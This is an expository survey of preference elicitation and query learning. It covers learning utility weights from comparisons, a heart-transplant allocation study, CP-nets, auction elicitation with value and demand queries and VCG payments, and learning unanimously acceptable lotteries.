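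Ge and colleagues describe a result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that uses this effect, and they extend it to other noise models. With n random pairs, the error in the estimated weights shrinks like √((m + log(1/δ))/n). For this to hold, the shop must know the shape of the noise, and the pairs must differ in every direction. The premium package violates the second condition, so the shop can't learn the split between delivery and warranty, with or without noise.

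Noise can also make prediction hard. Ge and colleagues prove that if the answers approach coin tosses as the two options approach a tie, no learner can predict choices efficiently under every distribution. The Bradley–Terry model and the other common models have this property. The proof uses a distribution that always produces the same pair of offers, which are so similar that the customer picks the better one with probability at most ½ + e^(−1/ε). For ε = 0.1 this limit is 50.005 percent, and the learner would need about 330 million answers to be 95 percent sure which offer is better.

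This theorem has limited practical importance because it allows every future choice to be between the same two nearly tied options. It also counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the customer's true ranking, which the customer's own answers contradict almost half the time. In that case, a shop could predict the actual answers almost as well by tossing a coin as by knowing the weights, and a customer who got the wrong offer would lose almost nothing. If the pairs are spread out enough that near ties are rare, the noise satisfies the Tsybakov condition, and Ge and colleagues show that a polynomial number of random pairs is enough.

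### Five weights in 44 questions

A shop that chooses its own pairs can recover the weights with few questions if the answers are correct. Suppose the customer's weights are 0.40 for price, 0.24 for delivery, 0.18 for the warranty, 0.12 for installation and 0.06 for financing. To find the largest weight, the shop first asks whether the customer would rather have the best price and the worst delivery or the worst price and the best delivery, with everything else equal. It then compares the attribute with the larger weight to the next attribute in the same way, and after four questions it knows that price has the largest weight.

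The shop next measures each of the other weights as a fraction of the weight of price. For delivery, it asks the customer to compare offer A, which has a price score of t and the worst delivery, with offer B, which has the worst price and the best delivery. The customer prefers A if 0.40·t is greater than 0.24, that is, if t is greater than 0.6. The shop doesn't know this threshold, but it can find it by binary search on t.

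| Price score t in offer A | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Ratio lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.240 | B | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.240 | A | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.240 | A | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | 0.225 | 0.240 | B | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

Ten steps narrow the ratio to an interval of width 1/1,024. Four such searches take 40 questions, so the total is 44. Since the weights add up to 1, the four ratios determine all five weights, each to within 0.002. Starting with the largest weight keeps every ratio between 0 and 1, so the shop never needs a price score above the maximum. Any method needs at least 43 yes-or-no answers to tell apart all the combinations of five candidates for the largest weight and 1,024 intervals for each of the four ratios.

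The method of Ge and colleagues similarly keeps track of the set of weights that are still possible and halves it along one axis at a time. At each step it works out which difference between two options would make that cut, then constructs a pair with that difference. This takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions. The method assumes the learner can turn any list of scores into an actual option, which is easy if the scores are the attributes themselves but harder if they come from a complicated formula.

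To handle noisy answers, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and take the majority answer. If the votes are nearly even, the weights must lie close to the current cut, and the search along that axis can stop. The number of questions stays polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ), but it can be far more than a person could answer. With five attributes and ε = 0.01, the learner has to tell a tie from a difference in value of 0.005. In the Bradley–Terry model above, the customer picks the better option in such a pair 50.1 percent of the time, and telling that from an even split takes over 400,000 repetitions. A customer fifty times as sensitive to differences in value would still have to answer the same question about 175 times, and each answer would have to be independent of the others.

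### How close to the minimum

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that any method that always succeeds needs on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons for d attributes, even if the person may also answer "equal". The proof uses the same counting argument that gave this minimum for halfspaces through the origin, and the third answer changes only the constant.

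They give the number for the method of Ge and colleagues as O(d log(d/ε)), which has the same order as the formula above. For six attributes and ε = 0.05, with base-2 logarithms and without constants, the formula above gives 26 and this one gives 41. The relative difference shrinks as ε shrinks, because log d stays fixed while log(1/ε) grows.

Both numbers depend on the assumption that value is a weighted sum. If we know only that higher scores are never worse, even choosing the best outcome for two people can take exponentially many questions in d. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this using profiles that divide their score evenly among half the attributes. Each person approves of an arbitrary collection of these profiles, and the learner has to find one that both approve of. There are about 155 million such profiles with 30 attributes but only 20 with six, so this argument alone doesn't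 rule out a more flexible model for a small problem.

### Asking people about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues used comparisons to find out what people want from the system that allocates donor hearts in the United States. They showed participants two sets of results for the whole system and asked which they preferred, whereas earlier studies often asked which of two patients should receive an organ. The results covered six objectives: life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel. The results didn't have to be ones that an existing policy could produce, so the learner could construct them freely.

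The learner begins with *cutting planes*. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and the learner chooses the next pair so that the new plane passes through a central point of the remaining set. To build the pair, it starts from its current best guess, moves in both directions along the line where it is most uncertain, and shows the participant the two resulting profiles. This works quickly in practice, but it can stall when the learner needs high accuracy, and nobody has proved a limit on how many questions it needs.

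After at most 30 such questions, the learner switches to *sieving*. It starts from a fine grid of millions of profiles, all vectors of the same length. The participant's favourite is the one whose scores are in the same proportions as the weights, so finding it reveals the weights. The learner picks a small random sample of profiles and sorts them by asking the participant to compare pairs. The resulting order rules out many profiles outside the sample as the favourite, on average eliminating at least half of the grid. The expected number of questions is guaranteed to be at most on the order of d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)). The earlier cuts eliminate further profiles, so the combined method needs far fewer questions in practice than sieving alone.

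Market researchers also use cutting planes in *conjoint analysis*, which measures how much customers value each feature of a product. The standard method can stall because it can produce almost parallel cuts, which remove little. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) offer another remedy in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. Their method first chooses a set of cuts at right angles to each other, then constructs the pair of products that produces each cut. Assuming that customers never make mistakes, they prove that every round of cuts shrinks the remaining set by at least a constant factor.

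In the heart study, 26 people finished, after answering between 17 and 74 questions (39.8 on average). Another 22 gave up, after about eight questions on average, and the study excluded them. More than half of those who finished had doctorates. The 39.8 average therefore describes only people who were willing to finish, and their weights may not represent the wider public's.

Each participant then answered ten random questions as a test. The estimated weights predicted 76 percent of the answers, or 80 percent when answers of "too close to call" are excluded. The second figure rises to 94 percent if we also excuse wrong predictions on pairs whose estimated values differ by at most 0.1. Some of the remaining errors may be the participants' own mistakes, but others may occur because their preferences don't follow a weighted sum. To check this, Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models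 13 participants' earlier answers and written explanations. The best model predicted 79 percent of these participants' test answers and the weighted sum predicted 82 percent, a difference of four answers out of 130. This result gives no reason to prefer the language models, but it doesn't show that the weighted sum is right.

### From weights to an allocation policy

On average, participants gave life years a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the distance that hearts travel only 0.04. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to score well under these average weights. They tested it on historical data from 2019 against the current policy and a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years. The *competitive ratio* is a policy's value under the average weights, divided by the value of the best allocation possible with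 full knowledge of future patients and donors.

| Result in the simulation | Current policy | Greedy policy | Optimized policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Transplant rate, socioeconomically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
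| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement from 0.66 to 0.95 doesn't depend on the details of the weights, since the greedy policy reaches 0.92 without using them. The weights mainly improve the transplant rates of the disadvantaged groups, with almost no loss of life years. The ratio shows that the optimization works once someone has chosen the weights, but not whether the weights are right, because it uses the same weights to score the policies.

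### Tests with wrong answers

Before the study, Zilberstein and colleagues tested several methods on simulated people with random weights for six objectives. When every answer was correct, their combined method needed about as many questions as the binary search of Ge and colleagues. Cutting planes alone took up to about 50 questions, sieving alone took more than 100 when ε was small, and comparing random pairs didn't reach the target accuracy within 250 questions.

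They then added a random error of up to δ to the value of one option in each pair. Binary search lost the most accuracy as δ grew, and the combined method ended with 30 percent less error. This is probably partly because a binary search can't undo a mistake, as in the price limit example. If each answer in the 44-question example had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all 44 would be correct 1 percent of the time. The combined method keeps weights that contradict an answer by a small margin, so a slight error won't necessarily eliminate the true weights.

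Noisy answers still affected every method. At δ = 0.1, the combined method had a target error of 0.05 but only kept its error below 0.35, so its estimated weights could point about 20 degrees away from the true ones. The guarantee for sieving assumes correct answers, and the version for noisy answers allows the error to grow with δ.

### Choosing from recorded pairs

Developers who train AI systems on human comparisons often can't create every pair they would like to ask about. For example, a robot that learns from comparisons between recorded movements can only ask about pairs of those recordings. Zhou and Biyik (2026) study this pool-based problem in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their learner trains a *reward model*, a neural network that scores movements to predict which one a person would prefer. The network has far too many adjustable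 numbers for the learner to track its uncertainty about all of them, so it tracks its uncertainty about 200 combinations of them.

Choosing the questions didn't always help in Zhou and Biyik's tests on 12 simulated control tasks. Each of five methods was limited to 60 questions, and a program generated the answers with Bradley–Terry noise. Of the three rules tested for picking the next pair, only one made chosen questions at least as good as random ones for all five methods. That rule uses the same measure of mutual information as Info-Synth, which avoids questions that the person would find hard to answer. Of the other two rules, one picks pairs for which the possible reward models predict different answers, and the other picks pairs whose answers are hard to predict.

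The questions can also reveal only what the recordings contain. If a robot's faster movements were always rougher, no selection rule could reveal how much roughness a person would accept for more speed. This may not matter for prediction, which the tests measured, but a designer who uses the reward model to train new behaviour could have the same problem as the shop with its premium package. In these tests, robots trained on the different reward models performed about equally well. When the answers came from a crowd of people, all the methods predicted poorly. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the people, since each method fits a single set of preferences.

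### Preferences that depend on context

A weighted sum can't describe someone whose preference on one attribute depends on another. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) gives the example of Susan, who prefers a black jacket to a white one and black pants to white ones. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and pants are the same colour, and a white shirt if they aren't. No fixed weight for a red shirt fits these choices, because the weight would have to be positive when the jacket and pants match and negative when they don't.

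A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, can represent such preferences. It is a graph with one node for each relevant attribute and arrows to each attribute from its *parents*, the attributes its preferred value depends on. Each node has a table that lists the preferred value for every combination of the parents' values, all else being equal. Susan's network has arrows from the jacket and the pants to the shirt. The shirt's table has four rules, and the tables for the jacket and the pants have one each.

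One outfit *dominates* another if a chain of improvements leads from the worse outfit to the better one, where each step changes a single item to one the tables rank higher. Some outfits are incomparable. For example, neither a black jacket with white pants nor a white jacket with black pants dominates the other, because the tables don't show whether Susan cares more about the jacket or the pants. A CP-net records how preferences depend on context but, unlike weights, doesn't measure trade-offs.

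A membership query asks whether one outfit dominates another. Koriche and Zanuttini restrict these queries to *swaps*, pairs that differ in only one attribute, because people find them easier to compare. Susan can answer an equivalence query without inspecting the learner's whole proposed network. For example, a household robot can lay out the outfit it predicts she will like best, and if she changes one item before leaving, her change is a counterexample.

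### Why watching alone can take too long

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that equivalence queries alone aren't enough to learn *acyclic* CP-nets, in which no attribute depends on itself through a chain of arrows. Their proof uses the method that Angluin applied to automata and DNF formulas. Suppose there are 1,024 yes-or-no attributes and Susan prefers a red shirt only if ten particular other attributes are all "yes". There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten.

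If the learner's network never recommends the red shirt, the counterexample is the situation with every attribute at "yes". Every possible Susan prefers red there, so the learner eliminates none of them. If the network recommends red in some situation, the counterexample is a situation where it does so with only 20 attributes at "yes". Almost every possible Susan prefers white there, because the 20 are unlikely to include all ten of her conditions, so the learner eliminates fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of them. This calculation assumes that the learner's networks have at most about a million rules.

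With membership queries, the learner can look for the parents directly. Suppose the robot has seen Susan choose a red shirt with black pants, so it lays out a red shirt again on a day when only white pants are clean. She changes to a white shirt. The two outfits may also differ in coat, hat and shoes, and the robot doesn't know which difference made her change shirts. It changes some items in one outfit to match the other, asks which shirt she prefers now, and repeats this to narrow down the items that could explain the change. In Koriche and Zanuttini's version of the example, two questions are enough to identify the pants as a parent of the shirt.

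For a network with n attributes, r rules and e arrows, the learner needs at most e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries and r + e + 1 equivalence queries. Susan's network has six rules and two arrows. If her wardrobe had 1,000 attributes and all but these three were irrelevant, the robot would need at most 20 membership queries and nine equivalence queries.

If each attribute has at most one parent, the learner can also handle counterexamples that differ in many attributes at once. It needs at most 4v + e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries and v + 1 equivalence queries, where v is the number of relevant attributes, e is the number of arrows and n is the total number of attributes. With four relevant attributes out of 1,000 and three arrows, that is at most 46 membership queries and five equivalence queries. All the membership queries are still swaps. This class isn't learnable from equivalence queries alone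 either.

These numbers are close to the minimum. Koriche and Zanuttini derive lower bounds from the VC dimension, which show that their method for acyclic networks is optimal up to a term of order e log k, where k is the largest number of parents. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) later gave algorithms that use only membership queries and proved that these are also near-optimal.

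The negative results concern exact learning with a teacher who picks unhelpful counterexamples, so they don't rule out learning from random examples. Koriche and Zanuttini cite a method by Dimopoulos and colleagues that learns complete acyclic networks from random swaps in time of order nᵏ, where n is the number of attributes and k is the maximum number of parents per attribute. With 1,000 attributes and at most two parents each, that is about a million steps, which is easy for a computer. With up to ten parents each, it is about 10³⁰ steps, so choosing the questions becomes much more valuable.

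Even with chosen questions, the learner may not be able to learn efficiently when an attribute has many parents. A table for 20 parents has about a million rules, although a short formula might describe it. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that, for tables that may leave some cases open, learning such a formula is at least as hard as learning a DNF formula with the same queries. Under the cryptographic assumptions discussed earlier, no efficient method can learn all such formulas. A designer can therefore expect efficient learning only if each preference depends on a few other attributes or the full table is small enough to write out.

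## Asking only enough to reach a decision

A shop that knows a customer's weights or CP-net can predict many of their choices, but it may never use most of that knowledge if it has only one decision to make. Suppose it has 20 rare stamps to divide between two buyers and wants the division with the highest total value to them. One buyer would pay $100 for the full set but no more than $50 for any incomplete set. The other would pay at most $50, even for all 20.

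The shop should give everything to the collector, because no split can be worth more than $50 + $50. It can establish this with 22 questions, by asking both buyers what the full set is worth and then asking the collector about each of the 20 sets that lack one stamp. It doesn't need to ask the collector about smaller sets, because they can't be worth more than these. To model both buyers fully, the shop would need a price from each for all 1,048,575 possible sets.

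This example comes from *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), which treats auctions of this kind as a learning problem. Each item is a yes-or-no feature, so a bundle of items is an input. A *value query* asks a buyer what a bundle is worth to them, which makes it a membership query whose answer can be any amount. The learner only has to find the bundle x for which f(x) plus g(everything except x) is largest, where f and g are the two buyers' valuations. It doesn't have to recover f and g themselves.

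### When the other buyer makes it easy

Suppose the items in Angluin's example of a secret combination are shoes, which a shop is selling to two buyers. Each buyer will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a matching pair, or for a secret bundle of one shoe from each pair. With n shoes, finding one buyer's secret takes about 2^(n/2−1) value queries on average, or 512 for ten pairs. But the shop can satisfy both buyers without learning either secret, by giving one a matching pair and the other all the remaining shoes.

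This works only because the second buyer is easy to satisfy. If the second buyer instead needs at least one shoe from every pair, the first buyer can never get a matching pair. The shop can then satisfy both only by finding the secret bundle, which again takes about 512 questions. Blum and colleagues generalize this argument. Given any partial model of the first buyer, they construct a second buyer who accepts a bundle exactly when the model predicts that the first buyer would refuse the remaining items. A division satisfies both only if the first buyer accepts a bundle that the model predicts he would refuse, which is a counterexample to the model. If the shop could always find such divisions with few value queries, it could run Angluin's DNF algorithm without equivalence queries. So if a class of monotone DNF formulas is hard to learn from value queries alone, and removing terms from a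 formula leaves it in the class, some allocation problems involving that class are also hard.

The shop can also find a best division with few questions when the buyers' full valuations would take too many to learn. Suppose there are 100 items and two buyers, and each buyer values a bundle by the best group of three items in it. There are 161,700 such groups, and each may have its own value. The shop can toss a coin for each item to decide who gets it, then ask both buyers what their share is worth. At most six items matter in the best division, and a random split gives all six to the right buyers with probability at least 1/64. After 191 splits and 382 value queries, the shop has found a best division with 95 percent probability. None of these questions depends on an earlier answer, so the whole saving comes from seeking only a best division instead of every group's value.

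### When the decision itself is hard

The shop can't always avoid the search. Blum and colleagues arrange n items in a square grid with √n rows. One buyer is happy with any complete row and the other with any complete column. Every row shares an item with every column, so the shop can't yet satisfy both. They then toss a coin for each item. The items whose coins land heads form one more bundle that satisfies the row buyer, and the rest form one more that satisfies the column buyer. Except in rare cases, the shop can satisfy both only by finding this split.

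With 100 items, any useful question to the row buyer must leave out at least one item from each of the ten rows, since the shop already knows that complete rows are acceptable. The answer is "yes" only if all the missing items landed tails, which has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. The same holds for the column buyer, so the shop needs at least about 510 value queries on average. In general, the number of queries grows like 2^√n, although each buyer's formula has only √n + 1 terms. Exact learning takes far more queries, 2^(n/2−1), which is over 500 trillion for 100 shoes.

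In a *demand query*, the shop states a price for every item and asks which bundle the buyer would choose. Demand queries hardly help on the grid, because the secret bundle contains about half of all the items and is almost never the cheapest way to satisfy the row buyer. In any row, the secret items cost at least half as much as the whole row with probability at least one half. If this happens in at least two rows, the secret bundle costs at least as much as the cheapest complete row, so the buyer can choose that row instead of revealing the secret bundle. The table shows the resulting lower bounds on the average number of questions.

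| Items | Value queries only | Value queries and item-price demand queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 510 | 47 |
| 400 | 524,000 | 25,000 |
| 900 | 537 million | 17 million |

### One question that replaces a million

For other buyers, a single demand query can be enough to find the best division. Suppose the shop has a desk, a chair and a lamp left. One buyer values each item separately, at $60, $30 and $10. The other values the desk and chair together at $100 and the lamp alone at $15, and values all three no more than the desk and chair. The shop asks the first buyer for the three values, then quotes them to the second buyer as prices. The desk and chair would cost the second buyer $90, for a gain of $10, while the lamp would bring a gain of only $5. The second buyer therefore chooses the desk and chair, which gives the best division, with a total value of $110.

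The method works because each item the second buyer takes reduces the first buyer's value by exactly the item's price, so the second buyer's best purchase also produces the best division. Blum and colleagues credit the observation to Noam Nisan. If one buyer's valuation is linear, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, n value queries and one demand query are enough (21 queries for 20 items), however complicated the other buyer's preferences are.

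Demand queries are strictly more powerful than value queries. According to *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a polynomial number of demand queries can always replace a value query, but for many natural classes the reverse is impossible under standard complexity assumptions. Part of this power comes from the respondent's effort, which the number of queries doesn't measure. A buyer may have to compare a million bundles to answer one demand query about 20 items.

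### From an exact learner to an auction

Buyers can hardly answer equivalence queries, so *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) replaces them with a question that buyers can answer. The procedure takes any exact learner that uses membership and equivalence queries and runs one copy for each buyer.

1. Each copy asks value queries until it needs an equivalence query.
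2. The shop computes the best division according to the current models, with prices that support it. At these prices, each modelled buyer is content with their bundle, and no other division would bring in more revenue.
3. The shop offers each buyer their bundle at these prices and asks whether they would prefer a different one.
4. If nobody would, the shop stops. If a buyer names a better bundle, the shop asks what both bundles are worth to them. The model must be wrong about at least one, so the learner has its counterexample and continues.

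The buyer's answer shows that the model is wrong, because the model implies that the offered bundle is at least as good a purchase as the one the buyer named. The shop can safely stop when every buyer is content. A division's total value is the revenue plus the buyers' gains, and no other division offers higher revenue or a larger gain to any buyer, so none has a higher total value.

Suppose one buyer would pay $100 for a desk and chair together, but nothing for a bundle missing either one. Another would pay $40 for a lamp or $30 for the chair, but doesn't need both. The shop starts by assuming that neither buyer values anything, so it sets every price at zero and offers each buyer nothing. Both say they would rather have all three items. The shop then removes the items that add no value for each buyer, as in Angluin's DNF algorithm. After seven value queries, it knows that the first buyer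 would pay $100 for the desk and chair and the second would pay $40 for the lamp. It offers them these bundles, still at a price of zero. Both are content, so the shop never learns that the second buyer also values the chair.

The choice of prices affects how much the shop learns. The shop could also have supported the division by setting each price equal to the modelled value. The lamp would then cost the second buyer $40, and the chair would be free because its modelled value is zero. The buyer would ask for the chair, and the shop would have to keep learning. Lahaie and Parkes conjectured that the shop learns less about the buyers when prices are lower.

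If a buyer has a list of t acceptable bundles drawn from n items, and each bundle has its own value, the learner needs at most t + 1 equivalence queries and tn value queries. These are the same bounds as for Angluin's yes-or-no formulas. The conversion adds at most two value queries for each counterexample.

This is consistent with the lower bound for the grid, even though each buyer's list is short there, because Blum and colleagues assumed that a bundle's price is the sum of its items' prices. Lahaie and Parkes allow a separate price for every bundle, and different prices for different buyers. On the grid, the shop can charge the row buyer $1 for any bundle that contains a complete row and nothing for any other bundle. A complete row then offers no gain, so the buyer asks for a free bundle that contains the secret one. The shop needs at most one more value query per item to remove the items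 that aren't in the secret bundle. For 900 items, this takes about 900 questions instead of 17 million. With item prices, the shop can't charge for complete rows alone, because the secret bundle and the rows consist of the same items.

The guarantee depends on choosing a language that can describe the buyers' preferences briefly. For a buyer who values 20 items separately, listing a value for every bundle would take 1,048,575 entries, but a polynomial with 20 terms describes the same preferences. A designer who isn't sure which of two languages fits may not need to choose, because Santi et al. (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, proved that if two classes are each easy to elicit with value queries, so is their union.

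Computing the best division in step 2 can be difficult even when the shop knows all the buyers' values. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm) studies formulas that combine items by adding their values, taking the highest, or requiring all of them, with each item appearing once. A shop can learn such a formula completely with on the order of n² value queries. But finding the best division between two buyers with such formulas is NP-hard.

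### How much stopping early saves

The procedure may have to learn everything, so its worst-case guarantee is no better than that of full learning. Lahaie (2007), in *A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation*, measured how many more queries full learning takes, using simulated buyers and 20 items. After each auction ended, the program kept asking until it had learned every buyer's preferences in full. With preferences written as polynomials, this took 17 percent more value queries for the simplest buyers and 44 percent more for the most complex. With another set of buyers, most of whom had very short lists of bundles, it took no more. These savings are much smaller than those in the stamp and shoe examples, which Blum and colleagues chose to show how large the gap can be.

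Accepting an approximate answer may reduce the number of questions further. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, put a language model between the auction and each buyer. In one version, the model asks an open question about what the buyer wants, then estimates the values of bundles it hasn't asked about. It multiplies these estimates by 0.75 to avoid bidding more than the buyer would pay. The best version found nearly optimal ways to divide the items with up to five times fewer questions than the learner of Lahaie and Parkes. The buyers were also language models, each working from a short written description, so their preferences were probably easier to summarize than those of real bidders.

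### Making truthful answers worthwhile

All these question counts assume truthful answers, but a buyer may gain by lying. If buyers pay whatever they say a bundle is worth, they will understate its value. If they pay nothing, they will exaggerate. *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments* avoid both problems by charging each buyer for what their presence costs the others:

payment = (the others' total value in the best division without this buyer) − (the others' total value in the chosen division).

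In the stamp example, suppose the second buyer values the full set at exactly $50. The second buyer would get all the stamps without the collector, but that buyer gets none when the collector takes part, so the collector pays $50. The collector's own answers don't affect this amount as long as the collector still gets everything.

More generally, a buyer's gain is the value of their own bundle minus the payment. This equals the total value of the chosen division minus an amount the buyer can't influence. Each buyer therefore wants the shop to find the division with the highest total value, and truthful answers let it do so.

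When buyers answer a series of questions, this makes truthfulness an *ex post equilibrium*, meaning it is each buyer's best strategy whatever the others' values are, provided the others answer truthfully too. This condition is needed because the questions one buyer receives depend on the other buyers' answers. If a rival plans to drop out after a certain series of questions, a buyer might lie to trigger that series.

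To set the payments, the shop must ask extra questions, because it also has to find the best division with each buyer left out in turn. With two buyers, this takes only one more value query each, since the best division without one buyer gives everything to the other. With k buyers, there are k additional allocation problems. Lahaie describes a way to solve them in a single run, in which each buyer confirms their bundle in the actual division and the bundles they would get if one of the others were absent.

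Stopping at a nearly optimal division weakens the incentive to be truthful. In an example from Blum and colleagues, two buyers agree that 20 items are worth $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $524,288, but each also has one secret bundle that is worth an extra 50 cents to them. Finding the best division can take over a million value queries and adds at most a dollar to a total of more than $1 million. The shop should stop early, but a buyer might then gain by giving a false answer that steers it toward a better division. The lie could gain them at most a dollar here, because the division can't fall short by more than that. If a shop accepts a larger shortfall to save questions, buyers may have a stronger reason to lie.

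### Finding a mix that everyone accepts

Some decisions need everyone's approval, whatever their total value. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study organizations that release an AI system only if every team involved approves. The organization can choose a *lottery* over several options, for example by sending 90 percent of requests to a powerful model and 10 percent to a more robust one. Each team has a utility for every option and accepts a lottery if the expected utility reaches the team's threshold. The learner sees only whether a team accepts each proposed lottery.

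The table adapts the paper's example with three options and three teams. The last column gives each team's rule in terms of the probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ of the options.

| Team | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold | Accepts if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ 1 |
| Legal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 8x₃ ≥ 1 |

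Each rule is a halfspace, and every question is a membership query. The learner may ask only about real lotteries, but this doesn't cause the trouble it did on a disc or a cube, because the set of lotteries over m options has only m corners, one for each option on its own. A team that accepts some lottery accepts at least one corner, so the learner needs at most m questions to find a first "yes" or show that there is none.

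To learn the sales team's rule, the learner first asks about each option alone. The team accepts options 1 and 2 and rejects option 3. The learner then mixes option 3 with each accepted option and looks for the *turning point*, the smallest share of the accepted option that makes the mix acceptable. With a share α of option 1, the team's expected utility is 0.2 + 0.8α, which reaches 0.6 at α = 0.5. With option 2 it is 0.2 + 0.4α, which reaches 0.6 at α = 1. Each accepted option's coefficient in the rule is 1 divided by its turning point, and the rejected option's coefficient is 0, so the rule is 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

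The learner still doesn't know the team's utilities. As with the weights learned from comparisons, halving all the utilities and the threshold wouldn't change any answer. It wouldn't change any decision about lotteries either.

The learner finds each turning point by binary search. If all utilities and thresholds are multiples of ε, the turning point is a fraction with a denominator of at most 1/ε. Any two such fractions differ by at least ε², so a search that narrows the interval to ε²/2 leaves only one candidate. For ε = 0.1, each search takes eight questions. Learning a team's complete rule takes three questions about single options and two searches, or 19 questions in total. In general, the number of questions is of order m log(1/ε) per person.

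### Learning only the rules that get in the way

Learning all three rules would take 57 questions. Choo and colleagues instead propose a lottery straight away and learn a team's rule only if that team rejects the proposal. Each new proposal puts as much probability on option 1 as the rules learned so far allow.

| Lottery (options 1, 2, 3) | Sales | Safety | Legal | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
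| 100%, 0%, 0% | accepts | rejects | not asked | Learn the safety team's rule |
| 37.5%, 62.5%, 0% | accepts | rule known | rejects | Learn the legal team's rule |
| 29.7%, 57.8%, 12.5% | accepts | rule known | rule known | Stop |

This takes 43 questions, and the sales team answers only three of them. With 1,000 people and the same three options, the procedure needs about 3,000 questions instead of 19,000 if only two people's rules ever block a proposal. Almost all of those 3,000 questions check whether people accept the current proposal.

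In the worst case, reaching a decision among n people takes on the order of n² + nm log(1/ε) questions. The n² term comes from checking each new proposal with everyone whose rule is still unknown. Starting with the people most likely to object helps, as does starting from a good guess, since n questions are enough to confirm a lottery that everyone accepts.

With few options, only a few people's rules can matter. If no lottery suits everyone, some group of at most m people has no acceptable lottery in common. If one exists, at most m − 1 people's rules determine which lottery the procedure settles on. A randomized version therefore learns the rules of a small sample of people, proposes a lottery, and makes those who reject it more likely to be in the next sample. It needs on the order of nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) · m log(1/ε) questions on average. When n is large, it learns only a small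 fraction of the rules, but it doesn't always ask fewer questions than learning everyone's rule would. Ignoring constants, checking whether people accept the proposed lotteries takes more questions than that by itself unless 1/ε is larger than n.

Choo and colleagues also prove that any method that is always correct needs at least on the order of (n − k) + (k − 1) log(1/ε) questions in the worst case, where k is the smaller of n and m. Even one person can require a number of questions proportional to m. So when there are many more people than options, such a method must ask most people something in the worst case, but it may need to question only a few in detail.

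The procedure may end by showing that no lottery is acceptable to everyone, in which case the organization should change its options instead of continuing to search. Finding instead the lottery that the most people accept is much harder, and is NP-hard even if the organization knows every utility and threshold.

These guarantees require exact answers, but in the last questions of each binary search a team must distinguish between lotteries that differ by less than one percentage point. Choo and colleagues leave noisy answers to future work. Also, if thresholds could be any real numbers, no finite number of questions would always be enough, because two people might agree on only one exact probability.

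They also don't consider strategic answers, although a team can gain from them here. Suppose the legal team, which needs only a 12.5 percent chance of option 3, rejects everything below 20 percent. The procedure then returns 25, 55 and 20 percent. The legal team's expected utility rises from 0.30 to 0.36, while the sales team's falls from 0.67 to 0.62. If the legal team rejected everything below 25 percent, the procedure would wrongly report that no acceptable lottery exists. VCG payments can't remove this incentive, because the teams don't pay for the outcome and the goal isn't to maximize total value.
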